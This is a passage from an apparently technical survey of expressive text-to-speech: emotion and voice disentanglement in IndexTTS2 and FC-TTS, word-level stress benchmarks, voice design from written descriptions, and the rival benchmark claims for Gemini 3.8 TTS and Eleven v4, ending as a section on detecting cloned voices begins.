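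One encoder computes a speaker vector c from the voice recording, and another computes an emotion vector e from the emotion recording. The token network receives their sum, c + e, along with the text. The flow-matching network doesn't receive the emotion recording, so the timbre of the speaker in that recording can reach the output only through e and the tokens generated from it.

Emotional recordings are scarce, so the developers train the token network in three stages. They first train it on 55,000 hours of Chinese and English speech, using only the speaker vector. They then freeze the speaker encoder and train the emotion encoder on 135 hours of emotional speech from 361 people. Finally, they freeze both encoders and train the rest of the network on the full collection again.

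### Removing the speaker from the emotion vector

Google's early style vectors carried traits of the reference speaker's voice into the output, and e could do the same. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues train the emotion encoder with a classifier that estimates which speaker e came from. If the classifier gives the right speaker a probability of q, its loss is −log q, which is small when q is close to 1.

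Training normally adjusts every network that contributed to a loss in the direction that reduces it. Here that would make e reveal more about the speaker. A gradient reversal layer, placed between the encoder and the classifier, passes e forward unchanged but flips the sign of the correction on its way back:

change to classifier = −η × (slope of L_speaker)

change to encoder = −η × (slope of L_speech − α × slope of L_speaker)

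L_speaker is the classifier's loss, L_speech is the error in predicting the speech tokens, η is the step size, and α sets the strength of the reversal. As the classifier gets better at recognising speakers, the encoder changes to make them harder to recognise. The L_speech term preserves the information in e that helps predict the delivery.

Suppose one number in e is higher for women than for men, and raising it for a woman's recording would reduce the classifier's loss. Ordinary training would raise it, but with the sign flipped, training lowers it until it no longer helps the classifier. If e revealed nothing about the speaker and all 361 people were equally common, the classifier could do no better than give each a probability of 1/361, for a loss of ln 361, or about 5.9. Even at that loss, a stronger classifier might find traces of the speaker in e.

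Zhou and colleagues never test IndexTTS2 with only gradient reversal removed, so the technique's contribution to that system is unknown. *Hierarchical Control of Emotion Rendering in Speech Synthesis* (Inoue, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares results with and without it in a smaller system trained on ten English speakers. Adding gradient reversal cut one measure of how much the emotion values revealed about the speaker by more than four fifths, but speaker similarity barely changed, from 0.505 to 0.511. Emotion control improved more. There was a rise from 0.278 to 0.369 in the score for how closely a recogniser's response matched the setting when the researchers turned up one emotion.

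Removing information about the speaker's identity made the emotion values agree with the recordings' labels slightly less often, 68.8 per cent of the time instead of 71.5 in one configuration. People express anger differently, so some of the information that identifies a speaker also helps identify that speaker's anger.

### Making a line fit the picture

In film dubbing, a line needs to last as long as the actor's mouth moves. Models that generate speech one token at a time don't normally fix its length in advance, so IndexTTS2 adds a duration vector to the input, taken from a table with one row for each possible number of tokens. The model also uses this table to mark each token's position during generation. If the user asks for 200 tokens, which last four seconds at IndexTTS2's rate, the duration vector is row 200, which also marks the position where the speech should end.

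In training, the developers blanked out the duration vector 30 per cent of the time, so the model also learned to generate speech without a specified length. When they requested lengths between 0.75 and 1.25 times the original, the number of tokens was off by at most 0.067 per cent. This controls only the total length, so a user can't use it to lengthen a single word.

### How well IndexTTS2 conveyed emotion

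To compare systems, Zhou and colleagues recorded 12 people reading three sentences in each of seven emotions. Emotion similarity in the table is the cosine between embeddings from a model trained to represent emotion in speech. The last two columns are listeners' ratings from 1 to 5.

| | Word errors | Speaker similarity | Emotion similarity | Likeness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 3.1% | 0.773 | 0.757 | 3.37 | 3.16 |
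| CosyVoice 2 | 1.8% | 0.803 | 0.802 | 3.13 | 3.09 |
| MaskGCT | 4.1% | 0.810 | 0.841 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| IndexTTS2 | 1.9% | 0.836 | 0.887 | 4.24 | 4.22 |
| IndexTTS2 without the extra training stages | 1.4% | 0.773 | 0.689 | 3.44 | 2.82 |
| IndexTTS2 without internal values | 2.8% | 0.869 | 0.888 | 4.15 | 4.15 |

IndexTTS2 leads the emotion ratings by a large margin, and the fifth row shows that this lead depends on the training method. That row gives the results with all of the emotional training removed, including gradient reversal, the choice of data and the order of the stages.

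The last row concerns slurring, which strong emotion tends to cause. The developers reduce it by passing some of the token network's internal values, which carry information about the text, to the flow-matching network. Without these values, the error rate rises by almost half.

The results don't separate cases where the voice and the emotion came from different people, although handling those cases is the main reason to have two recordings. A system could score well on this test by copying both from the same speaker.

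The Index Speech Team's *IndexTTS 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that keeps the same design, halves the number of tokens per second and generates speech 2.28 times faster. This version adds Japanese, Spanish and Arabic, and the report says that emotion carries over into languages for which the team had no emotional training data.

### FC-TTS: the voice first, then the style

*FC-TTS* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), from Qualcomm, uses a codec that divides speech into separate tokens for prosody, content and fine acoustic detail, plus one vector for the speaker's timbre. It takes timbre from one recording and prosody tokens from another, and discards the content and detail tokens, which could leak information between the two.

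Timbre and style enter at different stages. The first network receives the text and the timbre vector and is trained to minimise average error, so it produces a blurred spectrogram. The blur is useful because the spectrogram can set the voice without fixing the delivery. A flow-matching network then sharpens the spectrogram to match the style recording.

During training, two more networks check the finished spectrogram by predicting the prosody tokens and the timbre vector from it. Without this check, the word error rate on emotional speech rose from 0.3 to 9.4 per cent and speaker similarity fell from 0.37 to 0.21.

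Lee and colleagues compared FC-TTS with a version of F5-TTS trained on the same data. FC-TTS received an emotional recording for style and a neutral one of the same actor for timbre, while F5-TTS received a single recording. Listeners judged FC-TTS closer to the emotional recording's prosody in 65.5 per cent of trials and F5-TTS in 8.9 per cent. But FC-TTS scored lower on speaker similarity, with 0.47 against 0.57 for F5-TTS. It also scored lower on ordinary audiobook speech, with 0.60 against 0.67, so emotion isn't the only cause of the gap. The researchers attribute part of it to the discarded tokens.

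A separate test did use different speakers for voice and delivery, combining two audiobook readers' voices with the actors' delivery. Listeners judged FC-TTS closer to the intended voice in 66.1 per cent of trials, and the codec's own decoder closer in 10.7 per cent.

### Categories, intensity, and arousal and valence

The simplest way to represent emotion is as a category. IndexTTS2 has seven: anger, happiness, fear, disgust, sadness, surprise and neutral. For each, the developers compute emotion vectors from several recordings and average them. A small language model can then assign weights to the categories from a written description, a kind of control that the next section covers, and the system blends the averages:

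e = p_anger × v_anger + p_happiness × v_happiness + … + p_neutral × v_neutral

The weights add up to 1. With 0.7 for sadness and 0.3 for neutral, e lies 70 per cent of the way from the neutral vector to the sad one, which should give a milder sadness.

Intensity can also be set separately. Inoue and colleagues train classifiers to detect each emotion and use the classifier's probability, from 0 to 1, as the emotion's intensity. Classifiers tend to be overconfident, so nearly every value would be close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore use a smaller base than e ≈ 2.718 in the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities. If the scores for "angry" and "not angry" are 4 and 0, the usual formula gives "angry" a probability of 0.98, while a base of 1.5 gives 0.84.

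A probability measures the classifier's confidence, which isn't quite the same as how angry somebody sounds. Still, when listeners compared versions of a sentence with intensities of 0, 0.5 and 1, they chose the highest setting as the most expressive 69 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.

Emotions can be described on two scales instead of by category. Arousal is how activated the speaker is, and valence is how pleasant the feeling is. Rage and delight are both high in arousal but opposite in valence, while gloom is low in both. The scales can describe moods that fall between named emotions. Inoue and colleagues point out that valence is harder to control through sound alone because it depends partly on the words.

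### What acted recordings can teach

Much of the training data comes from people performing emotions on request. In the Emotional Speech Dataset (ESD), which supplies 29 of the 135 hours of emotional speech used to train IndexTTS2, speakers read the same sentences in five ways: neutral, angry, happy, sad and surprised. Because every sentence occurs with every emotion, a model can learn from ESD how anger changes pitch, loudness and timing, but not which sentences call for anger.

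Acted collections are also narrow. RAVDESS, which Lee and colleagues used for their emotional tests, contains only two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door". This limited text explains FC-TTS's error rate of 0.3 per cent, and the tests don't show how the system would handle a page of dialogue.

Generating more speech from a narrow set of recordings helps only up to a point. In *Word-Level Emotional Expression Control in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used ESD recordings as samples to generate training speech for their system, WeSCon. Performance peaked at 500 hours and then declined, which they attribute to ESD's small range of emotions and speakers.

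### Changing emotion within a sentence

ESD labels whole sentences, but a speaker's emotion can change within a sentence. WeSCon produces such changes without any recordings that contain them. It divides the text where the emotion should change and has CosyVoice 2 speak each part using a different emotional sample. To avoid an audible join, it adds the end of each part to the sample for the next, so that the model continues from there. Stretching the sample's tokens slows the speech, and shortening them speeds it up.

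This takes several rounds of generation, so Wang and colleagues use the results to train a second model that needs only one round. An added mechanism steers the second model's attention towards the sample with the right emotion for each word.

Fifteen listeners rated the naturalness of the transitions at 3.93 for WeSCon and 2.84 for F5-TTS, which had to join separately generated parts. For matching the intended emotion, WeSCon scored 3.70 and F5-TTS 3.63, too close to show a difference between the systems. WeSCon switches directly from one emotion to the next, whereas a person's anger may turn to hurt before it becomes sadness.

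Inoue and colleagues set intensity word by word, and even phoneme by phoneme. When they changed it for three words in a sentence, listeners picked the strongest setting as the most expressive 80 per cent of the time.

### Raising the pitch of one word

Emphasis needs finer control than emotion, because a speaker may stress a single word in a calm sentence. Models with explicit predictors, such as FastSpeech 2 and the similar FastPitch, let a user overwrite the predicted values for one word.

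Take the sentence "I didn't say you stole the money" and suppose the model predicts a pitch of 200 hertz for the vowel in "stole". Pitch differences are usually measured in semitones. Twelve semitones double the frequency, so raising a pitch by n semitones gives

new pitch = old pitch × 2^(n/12)

Raising a 200-hertz voice by four semitones gives 200 × 2^(4/12) = 200 × 1.26, or about 252 hertz. For a man speaking at 100 hertz, the same step gives 126 hertz. Adding 52 hertz to his pitch instead would raise it by more than seven semitones and sound far more dramatic.

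The user can also lengthen "stole" from 32 frames to 40 and, in FastSpeech 2, increase its energy, which corresponds roughly to loudness. The model repeats each phoneme's representation to fill its new number of frames, adds the altered pitch and energy, and generates the spectrogram. The other words keep their predicted settings.

Editing the values for a whole sentence is laborious because natural pitch wavers constantly. In *DrawSpeech*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) let the user draw a rough curve instead, and their model fills in the detail. They drew four curves for the sentence about the money, and each time the highest pitch fell on the intended word.

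Direct editing can also go wrong. Replacing FastSpeech 2's predictions with rough curves gave a naturalness score of only 2.40 out of 5. Using the curves to adjust its predictions gave 3.37, but the speech followed the curves less closely. DrawSpeech scored 4.49. The test used 20 clips in a single voice, and FastSpeech 2 had never been trained on such curves.

### Which word to stress

Stress changes meaning by marking a contrast, as in the sentence about Anna's drive to Leeds. In "I didn't say you stole the money", stress on "you" suggests that somebody else stole it, while stress on "say" suggests that the speaker only hinted at the theft. A system reading this sentence in a conversation has to infer the contrast from what came before.

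*Knowing What to Stress* (Turetzky, Dekel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems can do this. Its benchmark has 113 sentences, each with two contexts that call for stress on different words. In "She published the essay in the winter issue", the stress should fall on "winter" if somebody thought the essay ran in the spring, and on "published" if somebody thought she had only sent a draft. Software detects which words the system stressed. To get both contexts right, a system has to stress the intended word each time and leave the other one unstressed.

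| | Intended word stressed | Both contexts right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, no context | 42.5% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-TTS, context given as an instruction | 38.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts, context given as an instruction | 35.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts, word marked | 51.8% | 11.5% |
| CosyVoice 3, word marked | 52.2% | 10.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, naming the word in text | 88.1% | 76.1% |

Context made no clear difference to any speech system. A text-only language model usually picked the right word to stress, so the contexts contain enough information to identify it. Marking the word helped, but the systems still often failed to stress it audibly.

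The absolute figures are probably too low. The stress detector agreed only modestly with listeners, about as much as listeners agreed with one another. Getting both contexts right depends on four decisions by the detector. If each were correct 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, flawless speech would pass only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). The detector's errors can't easily explain why marking the word helped, since the same detector scored every condition. The test did not include Gemini 3.8 TTS or Eleven v4, which the next section covers.

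Misplaced stress can also be corrected after the speech has been generated. In *Diagnose, Then Refine* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model that accepts audio identifies faults and writes instructions, such as which word to stress. A second speech model then produces the sentence again. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested at identifying stressed words, found 88 per cent of those that professional annotators had marked, but the annotators had marked only a little over half of the words it identified. Because the second model regenerates the whole sentence, the correction can change other words and even the voice.

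### Whether the voice survives strong emotion

Hu and colleagues' attempt to make Qwen3-TTS more expressive shows how far current methods are from completely separating emotion from voice. Their version needs no emotional recording because it takes the delivery from the text. They trained it first on pairs of better and worse readings, then with rewards for expression, sound quality, accuracy and speaker similarity. Finally, they trained the model to match, when given a flat sample, its own behaviour when given a lively one. The emotion score comes from EmergentTTS-Eval, and the speaker similarity score is for English.

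| | Emotion score | Speaker similarity | Likeness, rated by listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.5 | 0.72 | 4.00 |
| After training on pairs | 66.8 | 0.55 | 3.80 |
| After training with rewards | 69.6 | 0.62 | 3.95 |
| After self-imitation | 81.2 | 0.59 | 3.80 |

Expression rose and similarity fell overall, but the reward step improved both compared with the step before, so some of the earlier loss of similarity was avoidable. In a test on one speaker, removing the reward for expression raised similarity only from 0.62 to 0.66 and cut the emotion score from 92.3 to 62.9.

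The gain in emotion is less certain than the table suggests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the benchmark's judge, also supplied the reward for expression, so training may have fitted the model to Gemini's scoring. Listeners' ratings of expressiveness rose only from 3.40 to 3.75. Gemini agreed with human preferences in 80.1 per cent of the pairs that Hu and colleagues checked, but models of this kind can fail badly on individual recordings. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (Dutta, 2026) describes a recording that six people all heard as fearful but Gemini 3 labelled happy.

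*Task-Vector Arithmetic for Emotional Expressivity Control in Language-Model-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a system where one multiplier sets the strength of the emotion. Lowering the multiplier gradually restored the target speaker's identity but weakened the emotion. Averaging the emotional adjustment over four source speakers, instead of taking it from one, preserved more of the target speaker's voice, which suggests that part of the loss of identity came from the source speaker's timbre.

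Another part of the drop in similarity may reflect emotion rather than a loss of identity. A real person's voice changes when they shout or sob, so an accurate copy of their shouting should score below 1 against their calm speech. That score should be compared with the score between the person's own calm and emotional recordings, which neither Hu and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report. The choice of comparison recordings could also explain why IndexTTS2's emotional training raised speaker similarity from 0.773 to 0.836. If those recordings were emotional, speech with the same emotion would sound more like them.

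Lee and colleagues add that researchers haven't settled where timbre ends and style begins, and give a husky voice as an example. If a speaker is always husky, the huskiness belongs with the voice and should stay when the emotion changes, but it belongs with the emotion if the speaker turns husky only when grieving. A few seconds of calm speech can't show which kind of speaker the system is copying.

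## Directing a voice in words: Gemini 3.8 TTS, Eleven v4 and open models

A writer can say in one sentence that a character's voice turns husky only when she grieves, which a few seconds of calm speech can't show. In September 2026 two companies released systems that accept written directions like this. Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS on the 23rd, and ElevenLabs, which specialises in synthetic voices, released Eleven v4 on the 28th.

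### A two-line scene

Suppose a radio producer has a short scene in which Ruth says, "Anna is driving to Leeds tonight," and her neighbour Tom answers, "In this snow?" The producer can direct the scene in four ways.

| Control | What the producer writes | What it should affect |
|---|---|---|
| Voice description | A Yorkshire woman of about seventy with a low, slightly rough voice | Ruth's voice in every line |
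| Stage direction | Worried, and trying not to wake the baby | The whole of Ruth's line |
| Inline tags | [whispers] Anna is driving to Leeds [sighs] tonight. | The words after the first tag, and a sigh before "tonight" |
| Scene | Both lines in one request, each with its speaker | How Tom's answer follows from Ruth's whisper |

Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* page lists all four controls, though only Flash TTS can create a voice from a description. The advertised scenes have two speakers, and users write the acting notes separately from the dialogue. Deutscher reports in *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models* (2026) that users can also choose from more than 2,000 ready-made voices or, with the speaker's consent, copy a voice from a 30-second sample.

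Eleven v4 accepts free-form tags. Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026), in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, give "[said angrily in French accent]" as an example, and tags can also add sounds such as light rain or a buzzing phone. They write that the model takes the whole scene into account, so speakers respond to each other instead of sounding like separate recordings joined together.

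These controls are less precise than numeric ones. With FastSpeech 2, a user can raise the pitch of one word by exactly four semitones, but "[whispers]" doesn't specify how quiet the whisper should be. The producer has to listen to the result and, if it is wrong, reword the direction or generate the speech again.

### Turning recordings into descriptions

Neither company explains much about how its models work. ElevenLabs mentions a new architecture and a new way to capture a speaker's identity but gives no details. Open research, however, shows how to build a system that follows descriptions.

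Such a system has to learn from recordings paired with descriptions, and these are scarce. Image generators could learn from the many captioned pictures on the web, but no comparable collection of captioned speech exists, as Lyth and King point out in *Natural language guidance of high-fidelity text-to-speech with synthetic annotations* (2024). One audiobook collection they used has more than 10 million utterances. At 30 seconds per description, one person would need about 40 years of full-time work to describe them all.

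PromptTTS (2022) limited its descriptions to gender, pitch, speed, volume and emotion. It used software to measure properties such as pitch and speed, then sorted each into high, medium or low. Three levels each for pitch, speed and volume allow only 27 combinations.

Lyth and King automated the labelling of 45,000 hours of audiobooks and covered more properties:

- Pace is the number of phonemes divided by the length of the utterance, without the silence at either end.
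- Pitch is the speaker's average, compared with others of the same gender. The spread of pitch within an utterance shows whether the delivery is monotone or animated.
- Accent comes from a classifier that learned 53 accents and was right for 86 per cent of its test recordings.
- Recording quality comes from estimates of background noise and echo.

The software sorts each measured value into one of seven bins, each with its own phrase. A recording with 45 phonemes in three seconds, or 15 a second, would be labelled "quite fast" if that bin runs from 14 to 16. A language model then turns the labels into a sentence. From "female", "Hungarian", "slightly roomy sounding" and "very slowly", it might write that a woman with a Hungarian accent is speaking slowly in an echoey room.

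Hai, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) set the boundaries of the pitch and expressiveness bins in *VoiceDesigner* by percentile, so "expressive" means expressive compared with other recordings. A reading that counts as highly expressive among audiobooks might sound flat to someone who wants a horse-racing commentator.

Mood is harder to label because no simple measurement reveals sarcasm or relief. PromptTTS took its emotion labels from a commercial system's synthetic speech, and Lyth and King left emotion out. For *EmoVoice*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with descriptions instead of recordings. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 22,000 sentences, each with a description such as "Expressing aggravated displeasure and discontent". The speech version of GPT-4o then performed the sentences in five voices. Software discarded clips with too many wrong words, which left about 40 hours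 of speech. The method is cheap, but a model trained this way learns to express displeasure as GPT-4o does, which may differ from how a person would.

### Training a model on the descriptions

A step-by-step model is conditioned on the description as well as the text. Training makes the codec tokens of the real recording more probable. Only the description indicates that the speaker speaks slowly or is Hungarian, so the model predicts the tokens better if it uses the description.

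Lyth and King's model uses cross-attention to take in the description. At each step, the network adds a weighted blend of vectors for the parts of the description. Google's model blended its style tokens in much the same way, but those tokens, unlike the words of a description, didn't already have meanings.

Parler-TTS is an open version of this model. *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts* (2025) used it to generate slurred speech for training speech recognisers, and gives the model's size as 880 million parameters. Parler-TTS receives no voice sample or speaker embedding, so the description determines both the voice and the delivery. Creating a new voice from words in this way is called voice design.

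Lyth and King's model produced the requested gender 94 per cent of the time but the requested accent only 68 per cent of the time, according to automatic classifiers. They suspect that accent accuracy was lower because some labels were wrong and some accents were scarce in the training data. Listeners rated how well the speech matched its description at 3.88 out of 5 for the model and 3.62 for real recordings. Label errors affected these ratings too, because the model could match a description better than a real speaker whose accent the software had labelled wrongly.

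Many voices can fit the same description, so a designed voice can change from one sentence to the next. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) reports that Parler-TTS varied the speaker's identity even after fine-tuning on a single speaker, and that it sometimes departed from the text. *PromptTTS++* (Shimizu, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) describes the speaker separately from the speaking style, so a user could keep the description of Ruth's voice and change only the description of her mood.

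Newer systems build on language models already trained on text. EmoVoice starts with a small model from Alibaba, trains it on about 3,200 hours of ordinary synthetic speech and then fine-tunes it on emotional speech. The instruction is to say the sentence with a given emotion. For expressiveness and following the instruction, thirty listeners gave EmoVoice 3.5 out of 5, PromptTTS 1.4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-tts 3.6.

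The language model's knowledge seems to have helped more with getting the words right than with conveying emotion. When Yang and colleagues started training from random values instead, the word error rate rose from 2.7 to 6.2 per cent, but software recognised the intended emotion almost as often, in 38.7 per cent of clips compared with 39.5.

The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* also treats voice design as language modelling, with the description as part of the prompt. Qwen3-TTS clones voices by a separate method, described earlier. Shen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *FireRedTTS3*, train Xiaohongshu's model of the same name to rewrite the instruction as a plan of 12 acoustic attributes before generating speech. Given "a nervous applicant in an interview", the model has to infer a suitable pitch, speed and volume. The plan could explain why FireRedTTS3 does well on instructions that only describe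 a role, but Shen and colleagues didn't test the model without it.

Training data also limits which voices a system can produce. Hai and colleagues note that audiobooks and podcasts contain few fictional characters, and that existing systems do poorly at whispering, nervous speech and monster voices. They made training examples for dragons, demons and robots by shifting the pitch and resonances of ordinary recordings and adding effects such as echo.

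### One description, many deliveries

If Ruth's direction is "speaking fast", many speeds will satisfy it. In *ControlSpeech*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a scale of 100 speed levels, where everything above 70 counts as fast. The description fits recordings at 75, 80 and 90. Many descriptions can also fit one recording. Ji and colleagues built their collection on *TextrolSpeech* (2023), which has 500 different descriptions for each style.

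This is the one-to-many problem again, with a description in place of the bare text. ControlSpeech handles it by predicting a mixture of bell curves for the style s, given the description d:

p(s | d) = π₁ × N(s; μ₁, σ²) + … + π_K × N(s; μ_K, σ²)

Each N is a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ, and the weights π add up to 1. In the real system, s is a list of numbers, but this example uses only speed. Suppose the curves for "fast" have centres at 75, 80 and 90 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model that minimises squared error would always speak at the average, 79.5. ControlSpeech picks a curve at random according to the weights and then draws a value from it, so about half the readings are near 75 and a fifth are near 90.

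Listeners rated the variety of styles at 4.05 out of 5 with the mixture and 3.66 with a plain text encoder in its place. Accuracy was also higher with the mixture, at 3.84 compared with 3.59. But the mixture only provides different degrees of speed, and a user who wants a speed of 90 still has to ask for several readings and choose one.

ControlSpeech takes the voice from a recording and the style from the description, and these can conflict, for example when the recording is slow and the description includes the word "fast". The system therefore represents timbre, content and style separately. Without this separation, the share of clips with the right speed fell from 83 to 52 per cent. Guessing among the three speed categories would give about 33 per cent. Accuracy for emotion fell from 56 to 24 per cent.

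### Three kinds of instruction

InstructTTSEval measures whether a system follows longer and vaguer directions. Huang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *InstructTTSEval*, took 2,000 expressive clips in English and Chinese from films, television and other collections. Google's Gemini described 12 features of each clip, and GPT-4o turned the descriptions into further instructions. Each clip therefore has three:

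- An acoustic specification covers the features one by one, such as a high female pitch and a pace that rises with panic.
- A free description conveys the style in ordinary prose and may leave some features out.
- A role gives only the situation, such as somebody phoning the emergency services about an accident.

A system speaks the clip's text according to each instruction, and Gemini classifies the speech as matching the instruction or not. The table gives the percentage of English clips that matched.

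| | Acoustic specification | Free description | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clips, 2025 | 96.2 | 89.4 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS, 2025 | 92.3 | 93.8 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts, 2025 | 76.4 | 74.3 | 54.8 |
| Parler-TTS (large), 2025 | 60.0 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-TTS, 2026 | 77.2 | 80.9 | 63.9 |
| FireRedTTS3, 2026 | 80.7 | 82.3 | 72.0 |
| JoyAI-Voice 2.0, 2026 | 84.4 | 82.3 | 63.4 |

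The 2026 figures come from *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Chinese retailer JD.com on its own system. Open models have improved greatly since Parler-TTS. But the version of Gemini that scored the 2025 systems is no longer available, so a different judge scored the newer ones, and small differences between the two years' figures mean little.

Every system does worst on role instructions, and a third of the original clips failed them too. GPT-4o invented each role from a written description of the clip without hearing it, and an actor can play a role such as a panicked caller in more than one way.

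In 2025 Huang and colleagues also found that no system could sigh or scream on request, and that only the Gemini models and GPT-4o-mini-tts could laugh. By 2026, ElevenLabs was demonstrating a yawn, and JoyAI-Voice 2.0 had tags for laughter and sighs. Systems remain weaker in other languages. *MINT-Bench* (2026), which covers ten languages, concludes that instruction following "remains far from solved", though open systems can beat commercial ones in Chinese.

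### How far automatic judges agree with people

Huang and colleagues found that Gemini's judgements matched the majority vote of three people on 87 per cent of acoustic specifications, 79 per cent of free descriptions and 71 per cent of roles. Half of these test recordings were paired with an instruction written for a different clip, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. The test was also fairly easy, because a mismatched instruction is often obviously wrong, whereas a speech system being evaluated usually produces something close to the request.

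Huang and colleagues note that Gemini's ratings may also be biased towards Google's speech, since language models tend to rate their own output higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS did outscore the original actors on roles by 13 points, and Gemini had written the descriptions on which the instructions were based.

AI judges are better at ranking systems than at scoring single recordings. Yang and colleagues compared human ratings of emotional speech with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The rank correlation was 0.94 for whole systems and 0.20 for individual recordings. There were only six systems, so a correlation of 0.94 means that Gemini swapped one neighbouring pair in the ranking. GPT-4o's correlations were 0.77 for systems and 0.26 for recordings.

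### Several attributes at once

Ruth has to be old, from Yorkshire, worried and quiet at once. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* introduces a test for such combinations, with 1,000 Chinese instructions that each specify two to four attributes. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each attribute separately.

| | Gender | Emotion | Accent | Timbre | All ten attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JoyAI-Voice 2.0 | 0.997 | 0.944 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.893 |
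| VoxCPM2 | 0.981 | 0.955 | 0.723 | 0.743 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.971 | 0.940 | 0.609 | 0.685 | 0.849 |
| MiniMax Voice Design | 0.952 | 0.906 | 0.522 | 0.700 | 0.841 |

These scores measure the share of attributes rendered correctly, which is higher than the share of instructions followed in full. If a user asks JoyAI-Voice 2.0 for an accent, a timbre and an emotion, and the three succeed independently, the chance of getting all three is 0.741 × 0.739 × 0.944, or about 52 per cent.

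JD.com designed the test, and its own system beat VoxCPM2 by only 0.004. Nine audio researchers agreed with the judge on 80 per cent of individual attributes but only 56 per cent of overall verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, agreed with the researchers on more overall verdicts (64 per cent) but fewer attributes (73 per cent). With that much disagreement, the gap between the top two systems doesn't show which is better. The low scores for accent and timbre are more credible because all the systems received them.

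A direction can also change things that the user didn't mention. In *Beyond Prompt Adherence*, Zhou and Wu (2026) asked three systems to make a cloned voice deep, bright or rough, and compared each result with a neutral reading of the same text. For "deep", between 71 and 84 per cent of readings shifted the right way. But of the readings that clearly responded to any of the three words, usually more than 80 per cent also changed substantially in something else, such as pace or loudness.

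Only 4.8 per cent of single attempts made the requested change without altering the words, the speaker or the other measured properties. Generating three versions and choosing among them raised this to about 14 per cent. The criterion is strict, and some side effects may be part of what people mean by a description. A listener might expect a deep voice to be slower as well, for example. Plain requests also had weak effects. When Zhou and Wu asked directly for a lower pitch, it fell by only 5 to 7 hertz on average. For a voice at 200 hertz, 7 hertz is less than two thirds of a semitone.

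### Two claims to first place

Google and ElevenLabs each claim first place, but on different rankings. Google cites the voice company Hume AI's Overall Quality Index, which combines reliability with expressiveness. Flash TTS scored 0.920, Flash-Lite 0.914, Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 0.840 and Eleven v3 0.706. Eleven v4 came out five days after Google's launch and isn't in that ranking.

Hume AI may not be a fully independent judge. Rechis and Cowen (2026) wrote Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*, and Alan Cowen appears to be the same person who founded Hume AI. The scores could still be right, but scores from a company with no such link would be stronger evidence.

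The models are closer on Google DeepMind's more detailed scores than on the overall index. For following a single style tag, Flash TTS scored 4.34 and the previous Gemini model 4.31. On Hume AI's voice design test, Flash TTS scored 71.4, ElevenLabs' Voice Design v3 70.8 and Inworld's tool 69.8. ElevenLabs led Google on voice qualities, 76.6 to 74.6. Google's clearest advantage was in accents, where it scored 60.8 against 45.4 for ElevenLabs and 35.8 for Inworld, although this was also Google's weakest result on the test.

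Google also cites Voice Arena, a ranking based on blind preference tests. In English, Flash-Lite had 1,087 points, Sonic 3.6 had 1,068 and Flash TTS had 1,061. On the usual Elo scale, a 26-point lead means that listeners would prefer Flash-Lite, the cheaper of Google's two models, to Flash TTS about 54 per cent of the time. In Japanese, Flash TTS led Eleven v3 by 184 points, which corresponds to a preference of about 74 per cent.

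ElevenLabs' claim rests on a ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester that also uses blind comparisons. According to *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), the ranking compares the companies' own voices, matched for gender and accent. On 16 July Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus was first with 1,237 points, but its margin of error overlapped with that of Simba 3.2, so the order of the two was uncertain. Eleven v4 took first place after its release in September. ElevenLabs also reports that listeners preferred v4 in 65 to 81 per cent of blind comparisons, depending on the competitor. That would be equivalent to a lead of roughly 110 to 250 Elo points, far too large to be due to chance, but the result comes from the company itself.

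Neither preference ranking tests whether Ruth whispers when the producer asks for it. Hume AI's style-tag score is closer to what the producer needs, but it covers one tag at a time and doesn't include Eleven v4. So the published rankings can't show which of the two new systems is easier to direct.

### Long recordings

Most of these tests use very short speech. Clips in InstructTTSEval average 11 seconds in English and 9 in Chinese, and the sentences in EmoVoice's collection last 5 to 10 seconds. A system can pass them all without showing that it can keep a designed voice or mood steady for a whole chapter.

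Google DeepMind claims a major improvement in stability over long recordings but gives no separate score for it. The closest measure on its page is human-like variation, where the score drops if the delivery over several turns is flatter or wilder than a person's. Flash TTS scored 4.58, up from 3.95 for the previous Gemini model, while Eleven v3 scored 5.00.

Small failure rates add up over a long text. A ten-hour audiobook contains about 3,300 passages of 11 seconds. If the system ignored the direction in 1 per cent of them, an editor would have to find and redo about 33 passages. A speech recogniser wouldn't help find them, because the words would all be correct.

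## Telling cloned voices from real ones: listening experiments and detectors

Preference rankings show which synthetic voices people like, but not whether listeners would mistake a voice for a human's or for a particular person's. Those two judgements can differ. A man who hears a clone of his mother's voice may find it perfectly human but think it belongs to somebody else, or he may recognise her at once despite a mechanical buzz.

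Researchers test identity by asking whether two clips come from the same speaker, and naturalness by asking whether a clip is human or synthetic. A caller posing as somebody's grandson has to sound both human and like the grandson, but one posing as a bank clerk only has to sound human.

### One set of clones, two experiments

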